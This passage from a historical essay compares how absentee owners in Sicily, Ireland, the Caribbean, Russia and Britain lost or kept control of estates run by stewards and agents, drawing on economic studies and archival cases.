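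The state could do little to help an owner regain control. Sicily usually had fewer than 350 policemen, about one for every 28 square miles, and many were former bandits. In 1877 the investigators Sidney Sonnino and Leopoldo Franchetti reported that the Mafia around Palermo had grown particularly powerful in the decade after Italy's unification in 1861 and was involved in every aspect of growing lemons. It influenced the choice of workers, negotiations with buyers and even the appointment of the castaldo, the salaried manager who ran a grove for its landlord. A landlord with the right to appoint his steward might therefore not be free to choose him. Once a landlord and a buyer had agreed on a price, somebody placed a fruit on top of the gate to show that the Mafia was protecting the grove.

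In 1872 Dr Galati, who owned a lemon grove just outside Palermo, wrote that a "man of honor" was using violence and extortion to make him sell it. Galati fully understood what was happening to him. When the interior minister heard of the case, he asked Palermo's chief of police for a report and then ordered two parliamentary inquiries, which historians have found very useful.

Other landowners used the Mafia too. In the early 1890s Sicilian peasants formed socialist leagues, the Fasci, to demand higher pay, longer leases and land. When a severe drought in 1893 swelled the movement, landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the Mafia to suppress it, according to *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020). At Caltavuturo in January 1893, mafiosi started shooting at a rally, soldiers then fired into the crowd, and eleven peasants died. Local elites also controlled Sicily's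 town councils, and kept taxes on land and buildings at about a third of the Italian average while taxes on staple foods were twice as high as elsewhere. But by then many of them were former gabelloti or their heirs, so the stewards had partly taken over the public influence that went with land.

### Did the great estates create the Mafia?

If absentee lords and their leaseholders created the Mafia, it should have been strongest where great estates were most common. Simply comparing towns can't settle this, because places with great estates may also have been poorer or further from the police, and either could have attracted the Mafia. *Unearthing the nexus* (Battisti, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses earthquakes as what economists call an instrumental variable. Land ownership doesn't affect where earthquakes strike, but earthquakes can change who owns the land afterwards. If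 towns that had stronger earthquakes ended up with fewer great estates, and later with less of the Mafia, this suggests that the estates mattered.

Earthquakes plausibly broke up estates. Battisti, Gravina and colleagues (2024), in *Educational Take-off and the Role of Wealth*, a study of Sicilian schools that uses the same idea, describe the earthquake of 1693, which destroyed 60 towns and killed more than 50,000 people. Afterwards the authorities cut property prices by a third, and the city of Catania could transfer ruined buildings to anyone willing to rebuild them. Tocqueville, who travelled in Sicily in 1826, thought the land around Etna belonged to peasants because the volcano's destruction had put off the nobles and monks.

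Battisti and colleagues found a significant link between great estates and the Mafia's presence in the second half of the nineteenth century, after controlling for the type of farming and other factors. This is the best evidence that the estate system itself mattered, but it depends on earthquakes having affected the Mafia only through landownership. That assumption may not hold, because reconstruction also brought public money, skilled workers and requests for tax exemptions, and another study found that the 1693 earthquake made city councils more democratic. The earthquakes were also concentrated in the centre and east of the island, while the early Mafia was strongest in the west, so any other difference between the two halves could produce the same pattern if the controls missed it.

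Oriana Bandiera's *Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights* appears to reach the opposite result. She models the Mafia as a seller of protection. A landlord who pays for guards sends thieves to his neighbours, giving them more reason to pay too. Each landlord benefits from buying protection, given what the others do, but landlords as a group may end up worse off than if none had bought it. In her model, the Mafia earns more where there are many small owners, because more of them will pay for protection that others lack. Using data from an 1881 parliamentary survey, she found that the Mafia was more likely to be active in towns where land was more divided.

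Another explanation is the lemon trade. The discovery that citrus fruit cured scurvy created a huge export market, and barrels of lemon juice leaving Messina rose from 740 in 1837 to almost 21,000 in 1850. The mayor of one town estimated that a thousand lemon plants made a profit of 14,000 lire, compared with 50 lire for a thousand grape plants. Lemon trees also take years to mature, and a thief can strip one in the dark. Dimico and colleagues used judges' answers to the same parliamentary inquiry, and counted a town as having the Mafia if its judge named the Mafia as the main source of crime. This was true of 51 of the 143 towns. Growing citrus raised the probability that a town had the Mafia by about 20%. When they used the length of the frost-free season to predict where lemons grew, the estimate rose to 54%.

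Their results may also help to reconcile the other two studies. Large plantations raised the probability of Mafia presence by 22% to 25%, which fits the earthquake study. Policies that broke up feudal land also raised it, which fits Bandiera's. But whether a town's land was actually highly divided made no significant difference. Dimico and colleagues suggest that the reforms made the barons' armed guards available for hire. The reforms also had the most effect where great estates had dominated, so the same place could be classed as a land of great estates in one study and as a place where land was being divided in another.

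Several other explanations depend on the weakness or harshness of the state. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2012), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, link the Mafia to demand for protection of sulphur, Sicily's most valuable export. Marciante (2023), in *When Nation Building Goes South*, links it to conscription and the government's violent campaign against draft evaders in 1863. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the Mafia started around Palermo and in some mining areas, and spread to much of the countryside only in the 1890s. They found that it was more common in 1900 where the 1893 drought had been worse, and that rainfall in other years had no such effect.

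If this dating is right, many barons lost control of their estates to gabelloti decades before the Mafia had a strong presence there. To take control, the gabelloti needed armed guards, a weak police force and absent lords, and they had all three by about the 1820s.

### Ireland's middlemen, agents and tenants

In the eighteenth century many Irish landlords, some of them living in England, let large tracts of land on long leases to middlemen, who divided the land and sublet it at higher rents. A lease might run for 31 years, or until three people named in it had died. These leases gave landlords a steady rent and very little work. When the population and farm prices rose later in the century, the middlemen kept most of the gain.

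Suppose a landlord let a thousand acres to a middleman at five shillings an acre, and thirty years later farmers would pay fifteen. The landlord still gets £250 a year, while the middleman collects £750 and keeps £500 without cheating anyone. As in the contract at Yasumoto, the owner gets a fixed sum and somebody else gets whatever the land yields beyond it. But Irish courts enforced leases against both sides, and when a lease ended the landlord could refuse to renew it and let the land directly to the farmers. From the late eighteenth century onwards many landlords did so, and recovered the income and authority that their fathers or grandfathers had signed away.

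Absentee landlords in Ireland relied on agents to set and collect rents and serve eviction notices. Many tenants never met their landlord and dealt only with his agent. The word "boycott" comes from one of these agents, Charles Boycott, who worked for Lord Erne in County Mayo. In 1880 his neighbours refused to work for him or sell to him after a dispute over rents. Boycott was carrying out Lord Erne's wishes, not defying him. Irish agents usually did what their landlords wanted, and the threat to landlords came from tenants.

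A special court for indebted estates, set up in 1849 after the Great Famine, had already led to sales by landlords who were mostly absentees. Even so, in 1870 only 3% of Irish farmers owned their land. The landlords also had political power. Gladstone, the prime minister who started the land reforms, had said in 1863 that their "social and moral influence" was essential to the country. His Land Act of 1870 tried to stop landlords from evading it by charging "excessive" rents. The House of Lords changed the word to "exorbitant", which let a landlord raise the rent beyond what a tenant could pay and then evict him without compensation. The Act also offered loans to tenants who wanted to buy, but fewer than a thousand took one.

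Then prices fell as cheap grain, and later refrigerated meat, arrived by ship from abroad. Harvests failed in 1879 and evictions rose. The Land League under Michael Davitt organised tenants to resist evictions and demand lower rents, in what became known as the Land War. Parliament responded with emergency police powers and a second Land Act in 1881, which gave tenants security of tenure and let them ask a court to set a fair rent. The court usually cut rents by 15% to 20%. An 1882 act cancelled about £2 million of overdue rent.

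By this stage the landlord had title to the land but could not set the rent or easily choose his tenants. Gladstone said he meant to make landlordism impossible. In 1884 many more rural Irishmen got the vote, and in 1898 elected councils took over local government. Landlords gradually lost influence locally.

The state eventually paid the landlords to sell. Under an act of 1885, it lent tenants the full purchase price, repayable at 4% a year over 49 years. The average price was 17.5 years' rent, so a tenant who had paid £100 a year in rent borrowed £1,750 and repaid £70 a year for 49 years, after which he owned his farm. About 25,400 tenants bought farms under this act by 1888. The landlord received a lump sum in place of a rent that the courts kept reducing. In 1903 the government agreed to make up the difference between what tenants offered and what landlords asked, on terms that representatives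 of the two sides had worked out together. In 1909 it gave the Land Commission, which ran the purchases, powers to compel some sales.

By 1929, 97.4% of Irish farmers owned their farms. Unlike the Japanese proprietors, the Irish landlords were paid for their title, and some ended up well off. Landlords in Britain, who faced no such scheme, kept much more of their land for longer.

### Ignorance, distance, force and the state

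One test of whether ignorance ruined an owner is what he would have done differently had he known everything about his estate. The Japanese proprietors would probably have done very little differently. They had officials on their estates, knew when rent was missing, and went to court about it. Ignorance came later, when they signed contracts that kept their officials out, so it did not cause the jitō to stop paying. It may then have cost the proprietors a good deal of money, since they could not tell how far the rent had fallen behind the harvest.

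Distance weakened the proprietors because they had no armed men nearby. But it can't be the whole explanation, since great temples were also absentee owners and kept their estates longer than many others. Unlike the proprietors, the stewards (jitō) had soldiers and a government that had appointed them and needed their support. After 1333, no central government could make the warriors in the provinces pay.

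In Sicily, an absent baron who didn't know what his land could yield would have accepted too low a rent from his gabelloto, but he would have faced the same guards even if he had known. The lemon groves are good evidence of this, because many of them lay just outside Palermo, close to the courts and to their owners, who still paid for protection. The landlords in Bandiera's model also pay for it, and they understand exactly what they are buying. A weak state explains why owners throughout Sicily were vulnerable, but as Dimico and colleagues point out, it can't explain why the Mafia appeared in one town and not in a similar one nearby. That depended more on what there was to steal and who had guards for hire.

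The order of events on Sicily's great estates suggests that control of force mattered most in whether owners kept control. The barons once had public power and private soldiers. They lost their public power in 1812, and their stewards commanded the soldiers. Agents elsewhere ran absentee estates profitably for generations, but they generally had no private armies and had to answer to courts.

Ignorance alone comes closest to explaining an owner's loss in the case of the Irish middlemen. A landlord who did not know what his land was worth could lose two thirds of its income for thirty years without any violence, fraud or help from the government, though the loss ended when the lease expired. Even a landlord who knew his land well might have signed the same lease, because few people in 1750 foresaw how much rents would rise.

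Irish landlords' later loss of title had little to do with stewards or with what the landlords knew. Reformers often attacked absentee landlords, but the rent courts and the purchase acts applied equally to landlords who lived on their estates. The courts set the rent even when a landlord knew precisely how much each farm could bear.

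## Estates that agents ran well for absent owners

Many owners of sugar plantations in the British Caribbean lived in Britain and left the running of their estates to attorneys, local agents with the legal power to act for them. An owner in Suffolk was much further from his land than a Sicilian baron in Palermo, and news of it took weeks to reach him. These owners are therefore a test of whether distance and missing information are enough to ruin an owner. For a long time, many historians thought that they had been ruined.

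### The "curse of the Caribbean"

Edward Long criticised the attorneys in his 1774 history of Jamaica. In 1931 Lowell Ragatz linked absent owners and their agents to neglected estates and old-fashioned farming, and in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) Eric Williams called absentee landlordism the curse of the Caribbean. Tarantiev makes a similar charge against Oblomov's overseer.

Hall (1964), in *Absentee-proprietorship in the British West Indies, to about 1850*, and several later historians replied that absence had many causes and many results. Some absentees were keen agricultural improvers, and estates under agents went on making money. Higman, in *Plantation Jamaica* (2005), argued further that owners could solve the problem by organising their managers well. Attorneys wanted to protect their professional reputations and good contracts rewarded them for results, so their interests mostly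 matched the owner's (high congruence, in Aghion and Tirole's terms).

One of Higman's two detailed cases is Golden Grove, a Jamaican plantation owned by Chaloner Arcedekne, who lived in Suffolk. His attorney was Simon Taylor, a planter. Wood, in *The Letters of Simon Taylor of Jamaica to Chaloner Arcedekne, 1765-1775*, prints four letters that Taylor sent him in four weeks in the spring of 1765. In one, Taylor wrote that the overseer wanted to hire extra enslaved workers to finish the harvest before the May rains. Taylor had consulted Malcolm Laing, who seems to have shared the job of attorney, and then told the overseer to go ahead. Arcedekne learned of the decision too late to object.

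A few days later Taylor reported a flood. It had carried away five bridges, drowned the small livestock and put nearly the whole estate under water, just when Golden Grove had seemed about to make the largest crop on the island. Arcedekne could not check this himself, just as Oblomov could not check whether it had rained. But Taylor sent the weights and shipping documents for each cargo to a merchant house in London, so the sugar that arrived had to match what he said he had shipped. Arcedekne had only his agents' word for ten casks sold in Jamaica.

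Taylor also had the public influence that came with land in Jamaica. He sat in the island's Assembly for nearly forty years, and the historian Richard Sheridan thought he may have had more influence there, for longer, than anyone else. Arcedekne sat in the British parliament for six years, which gave him some influence, but not in Jamaica, where his estate was. *The West Indies in 1837*, an attack on absenteeism, complains that the agents hired to look after private estates also made the colonies' laws and held most of the power to carry them out.

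Higman tried to test how well attorneys did by looking at which estates survived the end of slavery. Jamaican estates that had attorneys in 1832 were less likely to have failed by 1847. But he points out that attorneys ran the estates with the best land, while most of the failed estates with resident owners were small and in poor locations. The estates with attorneys might therefore have survived no matter who ran them.

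Gosse, in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica, 1807-1838*, takes a much less favourable view. He describes output and productivity falling after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, even though many estates installed steam engines, and partly blames an "ambiguous management structure" that planters never reformed. His account gives good reason to doubt that Jamaican plantations were well run, but it doesn't show that resident owners would have run them better.

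### Owners and agents on St Vincent

Settling that requires comparing estates run by agents with estates run by their owners, but Jamaica's surviving records contain little about the latter. Smith and Forster (2018), in *‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?*, used records from St Vincent and the Grenadines, which for most of the period from 1805 to 1829 made more sugar than any other British West Indian colony except Jamaica. Planters there had to declare their crops each year for a local tax. From 1817 there was also a register of enslaved people, and whoever filled it in had to state his role, such as owner, attorney or trustee.

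Smith and Forster matched the two sets of records for 1814 to 1829, which gave them 1,454 yearly observations on 108 sugar estates. A hogshead, the unit in the table, was a cask holding about 1,500 pounds of sugar.

| | Sugar per year (hogsheads) | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average when the owner ran the estate | 144 | £6,778 |
| Average when an agent ran the estate | 193 | £9,092 |
| Agents' lead, allowing for location and year | 45 | £2,400 |
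| Agents' lead, comparing each estate with itself | −4 | £29 |

The fourth row shows that agents weren't much better than owners, although the first three rows make them look that way. Suppose a fertile estate makes 300 hogsheads a year under an agent and a stony one makes 100 under its owner. A simple comparison would credit the agent with output that was due to better soil. Smith and Forster therefore used fixed effects, which give each estate its own baseline to account for anything about it that doesn't change, such as soil, altitude and climate. They then checked whether an estate did better or worse than its baseline in years when an agent ran it, after allowing for good and bad years across the colony. The result depends on the 46 estates that switched between owner and agent at least once. Another 49 were always run by agents, and 13 always by their owners.

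Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. The margin of error on the sugar figure is about 12 hogsheads either way, so agents might have reduced output by up to 15 hogsheads a year, about 8% of an average crop, or raised it by up to 8 hogsheads. That range rules out the disaster that Williams's phrase suggests, but not a modest loss. Smith and Forster also counted tenants and executors as agents, although a tenant who leases an estate is working largely for himself.

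Fixed effects can't correct for why an estate switched. At Rabacca, output grew under the owner until 1818, and then an agent took over. If owners tended to leave after their best years, the agents' results would partly reflect when they started. This is plausible, since Cowton and O'Shaughnessy write in *Absentee Control of Sugar Plantations in the British West Indies* that many planters who had grown rich went back to Britain to enjoy their wealth and kept their plantations.

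Smith and Forster therefore looked for owners who stopped running their estates for reasons unrelated to the sugar harvest. Yellow fever and malaria killed many Europeans in the Caribbean, and 7 to 11 percent of soldiers stationed there died each year. On eight estates, the owner in charge died without a natural successor and an agent took over. They found no sign that these deaths followed unusually good or bad harvests, so they used the deaths as an instrumental variable, much as the Sicilian study used earthquakes.

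When John McCaul of Belvedere died in 1823, output dipped and then recovered. The change to an agent made little difference at Golden Vale, Kingstown Park and Kingswood, and the average crop was larger under the agent at Rose Bank and Reversion. Across the group, Smith and Forster estimate that agents added about 8 hogsheads a year, but the margin of error is about 33 either way. From eight deaths, we can't conclude much more than that the estates did not collapse.

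Agents ran 59% of the colony's estates in 1817 and 74% in 1829. The share rose mainly because small estates closed, especially owner-run cotton estates in the Grenadines, while the number run by agents hardly changed. Negligence also doesn't seem to have been widespread among the colony's managers. When Britain relaxed restrictions on trade with the United States in 1822, planters quickly made less rum and exported more molasses, which had become more profitable.

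### What the sugar figures leave out

Smith and Forster had no data on costs, so they couldn't measure profit. An agent who overpaid his friends for supplies, or took too much commission, could have made as much sugar as an honest one. An agent who stole sugar before declaring the crop would have lowered his estate's recorded output, so the results count against widespread theft of that kind, unless resident owners were hiding just as much from the tax collector. The figures also don't show whether agents obeyed the owners, so Arcedekne might have been delighted with his crop and still have had no say in how Taylor produced it.

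Smith, in *Managing a West Indian Interest*, looks at profit on the estates of the Lascelles family, who acquired more than 27,000 acres and nearly 3,000 enslaved people in the fourteen years after 1773 and had up to 24 estates to manage. In the 1790s the estates kept a low and falling share of their revenue after costs, and their returns were below the industry average. Both measures improved between 1805 and 1820, after the family had introduced more systematic bookkeeping, watched costs more closely, and sold, merged or abandoned its least efficient properties. The family remained absent throughout, so the improvement apparently came from how it supervised its agents. Stewart (2010), in *A Contingency Theory Perspective on Management Control System Design*, describes large rice plantations in the United States that were also very profitable for absent owners, under hired managers who sent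 them regular reports.

Managers forced enslaved people to produce all this output. When Higman praises the attorneys' efficiency, he means that they "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system and the people it oppressed". A large crop shows that an agent served his owner, but not that he was a good steward in any wider sense, since the crop may have been large because he was especially brutal.

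In 1818 the absentee owner of Hordley, another Jamaican plantation, visited it. He had heard that it was the best managed estate on the island, and his agent had told him that the people there were the most contented. The land was in good order, but the agent, an excellent planter, paid attention only to the soil and refused to listen to complaints, so the white book-keepers under him could do as they liked. One of them had kicked a woman in the womb and crippled her for life. The owner dismissed a book-keeper, arranged for a neighbour to hear complaints, and left after about a week, with the people of Hordley still enslaved.

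Cruelty could harm the owner's finances too, since he counted the people he enslaved as part of his capital. An agent whose commission depended on this year's crop had a reason to work people to exhaustion and leave the consequences to his successor. Gosse describes an enslaved population in Jamaica that was shrinking and whose health was getting seriously worse. An owner who looked only at annual crop figures might not notice such a decline for years, and might think all that time that he had an excellent agent.

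### Land agents in Britain and Ireland

British and Irish landowners also relied on agents, but here the tenants were free to leave and the owner could usually be reached by letter. Tindley, Rees and Reilly (2018), in *The Land Agent*, treat these agents as one of the most powerful tools of the landed classes. According to the *Introduction* (2018) to their book, an agent who lived on the estate collected rents, organised repairs and improvements, dealt with tenants and planned for the future. Most agents needed a good knowledge of the law, and some law firms ran estates for generations. Agents often earned far more than doctors, clergymen or teachers, and many held several local offices at once.

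In parts of Scotland, Wales and Ireland, people still remember some agents by name as tyrants. As Boycott's case showed, that reputation is weak evidence of whether they obeyed their employers, and a landlord may have been happy for his agent to take the blame. The local offices are also harder to interpret than Simon Taylor's seat in the Assembly, because an agent on a local board might have been speaking for the landowner or gaining influence that the landowner would otherwise have had.

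Some of the owners who did well stayed involved without being experts. *Agents and professionalisation*, a study of the Egremont estates between about 1770 and 1860, describes Lord Egremont as coordinating the men who worked for him, rather than farming hands-on or neglecting his land. *The Marquis of Anglesey* (Beardmore, 2020) shows that the Marquis, who lived away from his Dorset estate, stayed close to it by writing constantly to his agent, William Castleman. Over the years the two men came to trust each other. Oblomov also benefited from trusting Schtoltz, but Anglesey could check his agent's advice against decades of letters about the same farms.

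### The Sheremetyev estates in Russia

The Sheremetyevs, one of Russia's richest noble families, owned some 300,000 serfs in 17 provinces. Nobody could know that much land personally, so the family had central offices in St Petersburg and Moscow. Serfs were supposed to settle disputes in their village commune, but its officials were often the village's richest men, and other serfs accused them of embezzling money and misusing common land. *The Demand for Extra-Local Forms of Dispute Resolution*, on the history site Broadstreet, describes an alternative the family offered at Voshchazhnikovo, an estate of about 3,500 people. For a fee, serfs could take a dispute to the landlord's administration. Local staff collected the evidence, but officials in the central offices, who didn't know the people involved, decided the case. From the late eighteenth century, more and more serfs used this service.

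Serfs trusted the Sheremetyevs' central office partly because of its record. The law didn't allow serfs to own land in their own names, so the Sheremetyevs let them buy it in the landlord's name, and there is no recorded case of the family taking such land back. The central office also overruled village elites in favour of poorer serfs, and ran at least one campaign against bribery among its own local officials.

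The appeals must also have been useful to the family. Serfs who complained about a corrupt official told the central office things he would have left out of his reports, and they paid the landlord a fee to do so. Local officials also had a reason to behave, because they knew that anyone they cheated could write to St Petersburg.

But it depended on the landlord's willingness to act. Dennison (2013), in *Contract enforcement in Russian serf society, 1750-1860*, notes that the poorest serfs couldn't afford the fees and that no serf could appeal beyond the estate. When one serf asked for help against a competitor from a neighbouring estate, the landlord sympathised but refused, because a quarrel with the other landlord would cause "great unpleasantness". The evidence comes from the administration's own files, which may make it look better than it was. A Sheremetyev who never read those files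 would have depended on his central office just as Oblomov depended on his overseer.

### How owners kept stewards in check

Owners had several ways to make a steward follow their wishes, and some required much less knowledge than others. Written instructions probably required the most, since an owner can't order the right thing without knowing what it is. The Sheremetyev administration gave detailed orders and recorded the results. *Serfdom, the State, and the Problem of Enforcement*, also on Broadstreet, quotes one note that officials had carried out an order for poor relief by 7 May 1824, and another that they had fined a serf called Ivan Titov three silver roubles for leaving his fields unsown. Such notes let a distant office follow up its orders, but they didn't prove that an order was sensible, and officials could falsely report that they had carried it out.

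Accounts were easier to check if the estate earned its income from rents. An owner needed a list of tenants, the rent each one owed and the ability to add up. A widow named Dryden, who owned Canons Ashby, did this herself instead of relying on her steward, and *Managing the estate* describes her shaky, almost illegible last entry, which she wrote after a stroke in 1790. A sugar crop was harder to check, because the owner had to know how large a normal crop was and how much a flood might reduce it.

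Accounts were a weak check on stewards because stewards usually wrote them. On the Bowes estates in north-east England, where stewards prepared most of the accounts, internal audits made them a more effective check, according to *Accounting and estate management in North-East England c.1700-1770*. Jamaican law addressed the same weakness with oaths. *The Trustees, Attorneys and Executors (Accounts and General) Act* (1904), which Jamaica's Ministry of Justice publishes, requires the agents of absent landowners to record a sworn account every year of the estate's produce and any change in its livestock. Within another eighteen months they must record a full account showing what the estate still owes them. An owner who knew nothing about farming could read this second account and see whether he was falling into debt to his agent.

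An owner could also send someone to inspect an estate. James Adam Gordon, who owned Fairhall on St Vincent, sent a special attorney there in 1824, and the attorney's reports sharply criticised the management. Gordon needed to know very little about sugar, as long as he chose his inspector well. Hugh Perry Keane went to St Vincent twice himself and complained of "villainous mismanagement". Even owners who knew little about sugar could uncover some kinds of wrongdoing by visiting. The owner of Hordley couldn't judge cane fields, but he could understand an injured woman's account of what had happened to her.

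An owner who used more than one agent could get a second opinion, unless the agents simply agreed with each other. Taylor and Laing agreed to hire the extra workers, so Arcedekne heard only one view. Egremont was better placed because he dealt with several men in different roles, but he had to know enough to choose between their advice. An owner with many estates could compare their results. The Lascelles family could get rid of its worst properties without knowing exactly what was wrong with them, although a bad result might be due to poor soil rather than a poor manager. Outsiders sometimes volunteered information. In 1817 an anonymous gentleman in Shaftesbury wrote to complain about the various stewards and agents who had been running Anglesey's Dorset estate.

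Professional reputation required the least knowledge from the owner, who could rely on what other people knew. Castleman was an experienced attorney and land manager when Anglesey's estate hired him, and he worked for other landowning families nearby, so cheating one employer could have lost him the others. Reputation restrains a steward only if somebody eventually notices the cheating and the steward wants to be hired again, and an AI agent may not want that. It also did not protect tenants or enslaved people, whose opinion of an agent rarely affected his next job.

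Most of these methods relied on the threat of dismissal, which was of little use to an owner who, like Oblomov, could not tell a bad agent from an unlucky one. Some owners reduced this problem by agreeing rewards and penalties in advance. In the 1790s the Lascelles family made its agents in Barbados sign a bond, which gave them something to lose if they performed badly, and gave them three-year contracts with bonuses that rose with performance. The owner then only needed to be able to measure the result. But the family's estates did poorly that decade, so bonuses were not enough by themselves.

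Finally, an owner could go to court, where he needed evidence and usually a good lawyer. Some legal rules protected him even if he knew nothing. The Jamaican Act limits an agent's commission on an estate's produce to 6%, and an agent who takes more must pay a fine. Half the fine goes to whoever sues him, so a neighbour or rival has a reason to bring the case before the owner learns of the problem. But the courts were not always independent of the agents. In nineteenth-century Jamaica the attorneys who ran plantations were very often justices of the peace, and the Act lets an agent swear to his accounts before any justice.

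## The British landed class since 1870: its wealth and its political power

In the 1870s, British landowners who left their estates to agents like Castleman still had all four parts of ownership. They held the land, drew the rents, could dismiss the agent and, as a class, ran the country. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) is the best-known history of what happened to them next. It covers the peers, who held hereditary titles such as duke or baron, and the gentry, who owned land but had no peerage. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, some 7,500 of these families owned about four fifths of the land in the British Isles. Around 6,000 of them had between 1,000 and 10,000 acres each, another 750 or so had up to 30,000, and a few great peers had more.

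Peers sat in the House of Lords by right of birth and could block bills passed by the elected House of Commons. They also effectively chose hundreds of MPs, and found posts for their younger sons in the army, the Church and the civil service. The nobility and gentry supplied 394 of the 652 MPs in 1880, but the landed interest supplied barely a tenth between the two world wars.

### Cannadine's account of the decline

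Cannadine's account begins in the late 1870s, when railways reached the North American prairies and cheap grain arrived in Britain during a run of disastrous harvests and outbreaks of livestock disease. Farmers could no longer pay the old rents. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) notes that rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27% by 1910. Owners of city land, such as the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford, suffered much less.

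The government then introduced death duties in their modern form in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. The top rate rose to 20% by 1910, 40% in 1920 and 80% after the Second World War. Families sold paintings and libraries to American collectors, and then they sold land. John Beckett, in *The Aristocracy in England* (1986), estimated that a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1917 and 1921. Cannadine thought that only the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries had transferred land on a similar scale.

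Landowners also lost their hold on public offices. A government report recommended competitive examinations for the civil service in 1853, but men with the right connections could still get a nomination to the Colonial Office until after 1900, to the Home Office until 1908 and to the Treasury until 1911. Then officials of the kind Weber described took over. Peers increasingly received honorary positions, such as mayor of a city or chancellor of a university, and the first four chairmen of the BBC's governors were peers. Company promoters put other peers on their boards to look respectable. These directors had formal authority, but most probably had very little real authority.

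Cannadine concluded that a few families were still rich but that the landed aristocracy no longer existed as a class and had almost no power. His reviewer agreed about the power, but thought the First World War had ended it and wondered why Cannadine had continued his account for another seventy years.

### What peers left when they died

Historians of the aristocracy have mostly relied on letters, estate ledgers, newspaper articles and well-known sales. The grandest families left the most records, and newspapers were more interested in families that sold their houses than in those that kept them. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) uses a more consistent source, probate records. When somebody dies in England or Wales leaving more than a small sum, the executors usually need a grant of probate, which records what the estate was worth. Bond and Morton collected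 every grant they could find for hereditary peers who died in those 160 years. They found about 3,000, covering roughly three quarters of the 4,000 peers who died.

They measured each fortune in two ways. Real wealth adjusts for rising prices, and relative wealth adjusts for the growth of the whole economy. Suppose a peer in 1870 left a sum that would buy what £10 million buys now, and his great-great-grandson also leaves £10 million. The family is as rich as before in real terms. But if average real income has risen sixfold, the fortune equals only a sixth as many average incomes and will hire only about a sixth as many gardeners.

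The average peer's wealth did not fall on either measure during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century. Serious decline came later, and the lowest annual average, about £1.5 million in 2018 money, was for peers who died in 1971. Fortunes grew again from the 1980s and eventually returned to Victorian levels in real terms, though not in relative terms. The averages vary sharply because each year's figure is based on only about twenty grants, so a single very rich duke can raise it a lot. The median is steadier, and the median peer left more than a million pounds in 2018 money in every period.

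In *Trajectories*, Bond and Morton date the start of the decline in peers' fortunes to the Second World War, but a later paper of theirs puts it between the wars. Much of the difference comes from how they date a fortune, since a probate grant records what a man had when he died, perhaps decades after he lost the rest. Fortunes turn down in about 1935 if peers are sorted by year of death, and in about 1922 if they are sorted by the year they succeeded to the peerage. A baron who inherited in 1922 and died in 1948 is counted in the 1940s by the first method and in the 1920s by the second. Governments were also giving peerages to businessmen much richer than the old landed peers, which raised the average and hid the early part of the fall. Neither paper finds a decline before the First World War.

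### What probate leaves out

Probate values leave out much of landed families' wealth. Before the 1890s they included no land. Afterwards they included land that a man owned outright. But most of the great estates were held under settlements, which tied up the land for the owner's heirs, and Bond and Morton exclude this land because the records included it only from 1926. Probate values also omit trusts and gifts that a man made to his children while he was alive.

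These gaps make the twentieth-century decline look larger than it was. As death duties rose, families had more reason to keep property out of probate. The economist Neil Cummins estimated that such hidden wealth accounts for 20% to 32% of the apparent fall in the wealth of the richest Britons up to 1992.

For the farming depression, the gaps have the opposite effect, because the figures leave out settled farmland, the asset that lost value. Bond and Morton's evidence therefore shows that peers' money, shares and other personal property held up, but not that their whole fortunes did. They reply that personal wealth reflects the settled estate, because an heir lived on its rents and saved out of them. That is reasonable, and a peer whose only income came from shrinking rents should have left less personal property. Because this wealth held up, they infer that many peers already had other sources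 of income by the 1870s. But a peer could also keep up his personal property for a long time by letting the farm buildings decay or by adding to the estate's mortgage, and neither would show in his probate.

Rents could therefore have collapsed in the 1880s and 1890s, as Cannadine argues, while peers' personal fortunes held steady, as Bond and Morton found. The two accounts disagree more directly about the causes of the later decline. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' fortunes and the price of farmland. Peers' fortunes rose and fell with those of the richest 1% of Britons, whose share of the nation's wealth dropped from about 70% in 1900 to under 20% in the early 1980s. This evidence suggests that peers lost money in the twentieth century mainly for the same reasons as other rich people, and that owning land was at most a secondary cause.

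### Losing Parliament and the counties

The political decline is easier to date. Until the Ballot Act of 1872 made voting secret, men voted in public, so a landlord or his agent could find out how each tenant had voted. The Act can't have been enough to end the landowners' dominance of the Commons, since they still had 394 seats in 1880. The Reform Act of 1884 gave the vote to householders in the counties, including many farm labourers. In 1888 Parliament created elected county councils for England and Wales, which took over roads, bridges and much other local business from the magistrates, who were mostly landowners. Many landowners won seats on the new councils, but they now had to stand for election.

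Landowners lost their local influence slowly. From 1870, elected school boards could build schools and pay for them out of property taxes, which fell mainly on landowners. Goñi (2016), in *Landed Elites and Education Provision in England and Wales*, found that between 1870 and 1899 the counties where fewer people owned the land raised less money for education and built fewer schools. This would be expected if large landowners could still keep local taxes down, as the Sicilian elites did, but the finding doesn't show how they would have done so. Poverty could also explain the pattern, since a county with a few great estates would have had many poor labourers who needed their children's wages.

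The decisive fight was over the House of Lords. The Liberals won a huge majority in 1906, and the Lords wrecked much of their legislation. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget with a supertax on high incomes and several taxes on land, to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The Lords broke with convention and rejected it. Lloyd George toured the country mocking them as "five hundred men, ordinary men chosen accidentally from among the unemployed". The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords' power to stop money bills and limited their power to delay most other bills to about two years. A second act, in 1949, cut the delay to about one year.

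Hereditary peers stayed in the House of Lords much longer. From 1958 governments could appoint life peers, whose seats ended when they died. In November 1999 the *House of Lords Act 1999* removed 667 hereditary peers, but a compromise let up to 92 remain, and by-elections replaced those who died or left. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended the compromise. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 hereditary members, all men, still had seats when the bill finished its passage on 10 March 2026. Three already had life peerages, and five retired or died before the act took effect. The other 77 lost their seats on 29 April. Two weeks later the government gave 26 of them life peerages, after the opposition and the independent members argued that they relied on the hereditary peers' experience.

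| Period | Political power | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1889 | Secret ballot, votes for rural householders, elected county councils | Farm rents begin to fall, but peers' personal fortunes do not |
| 1890–1918 | The Lords lose their veto in 1911 | Death duties begin, and personal fortunes hold up |
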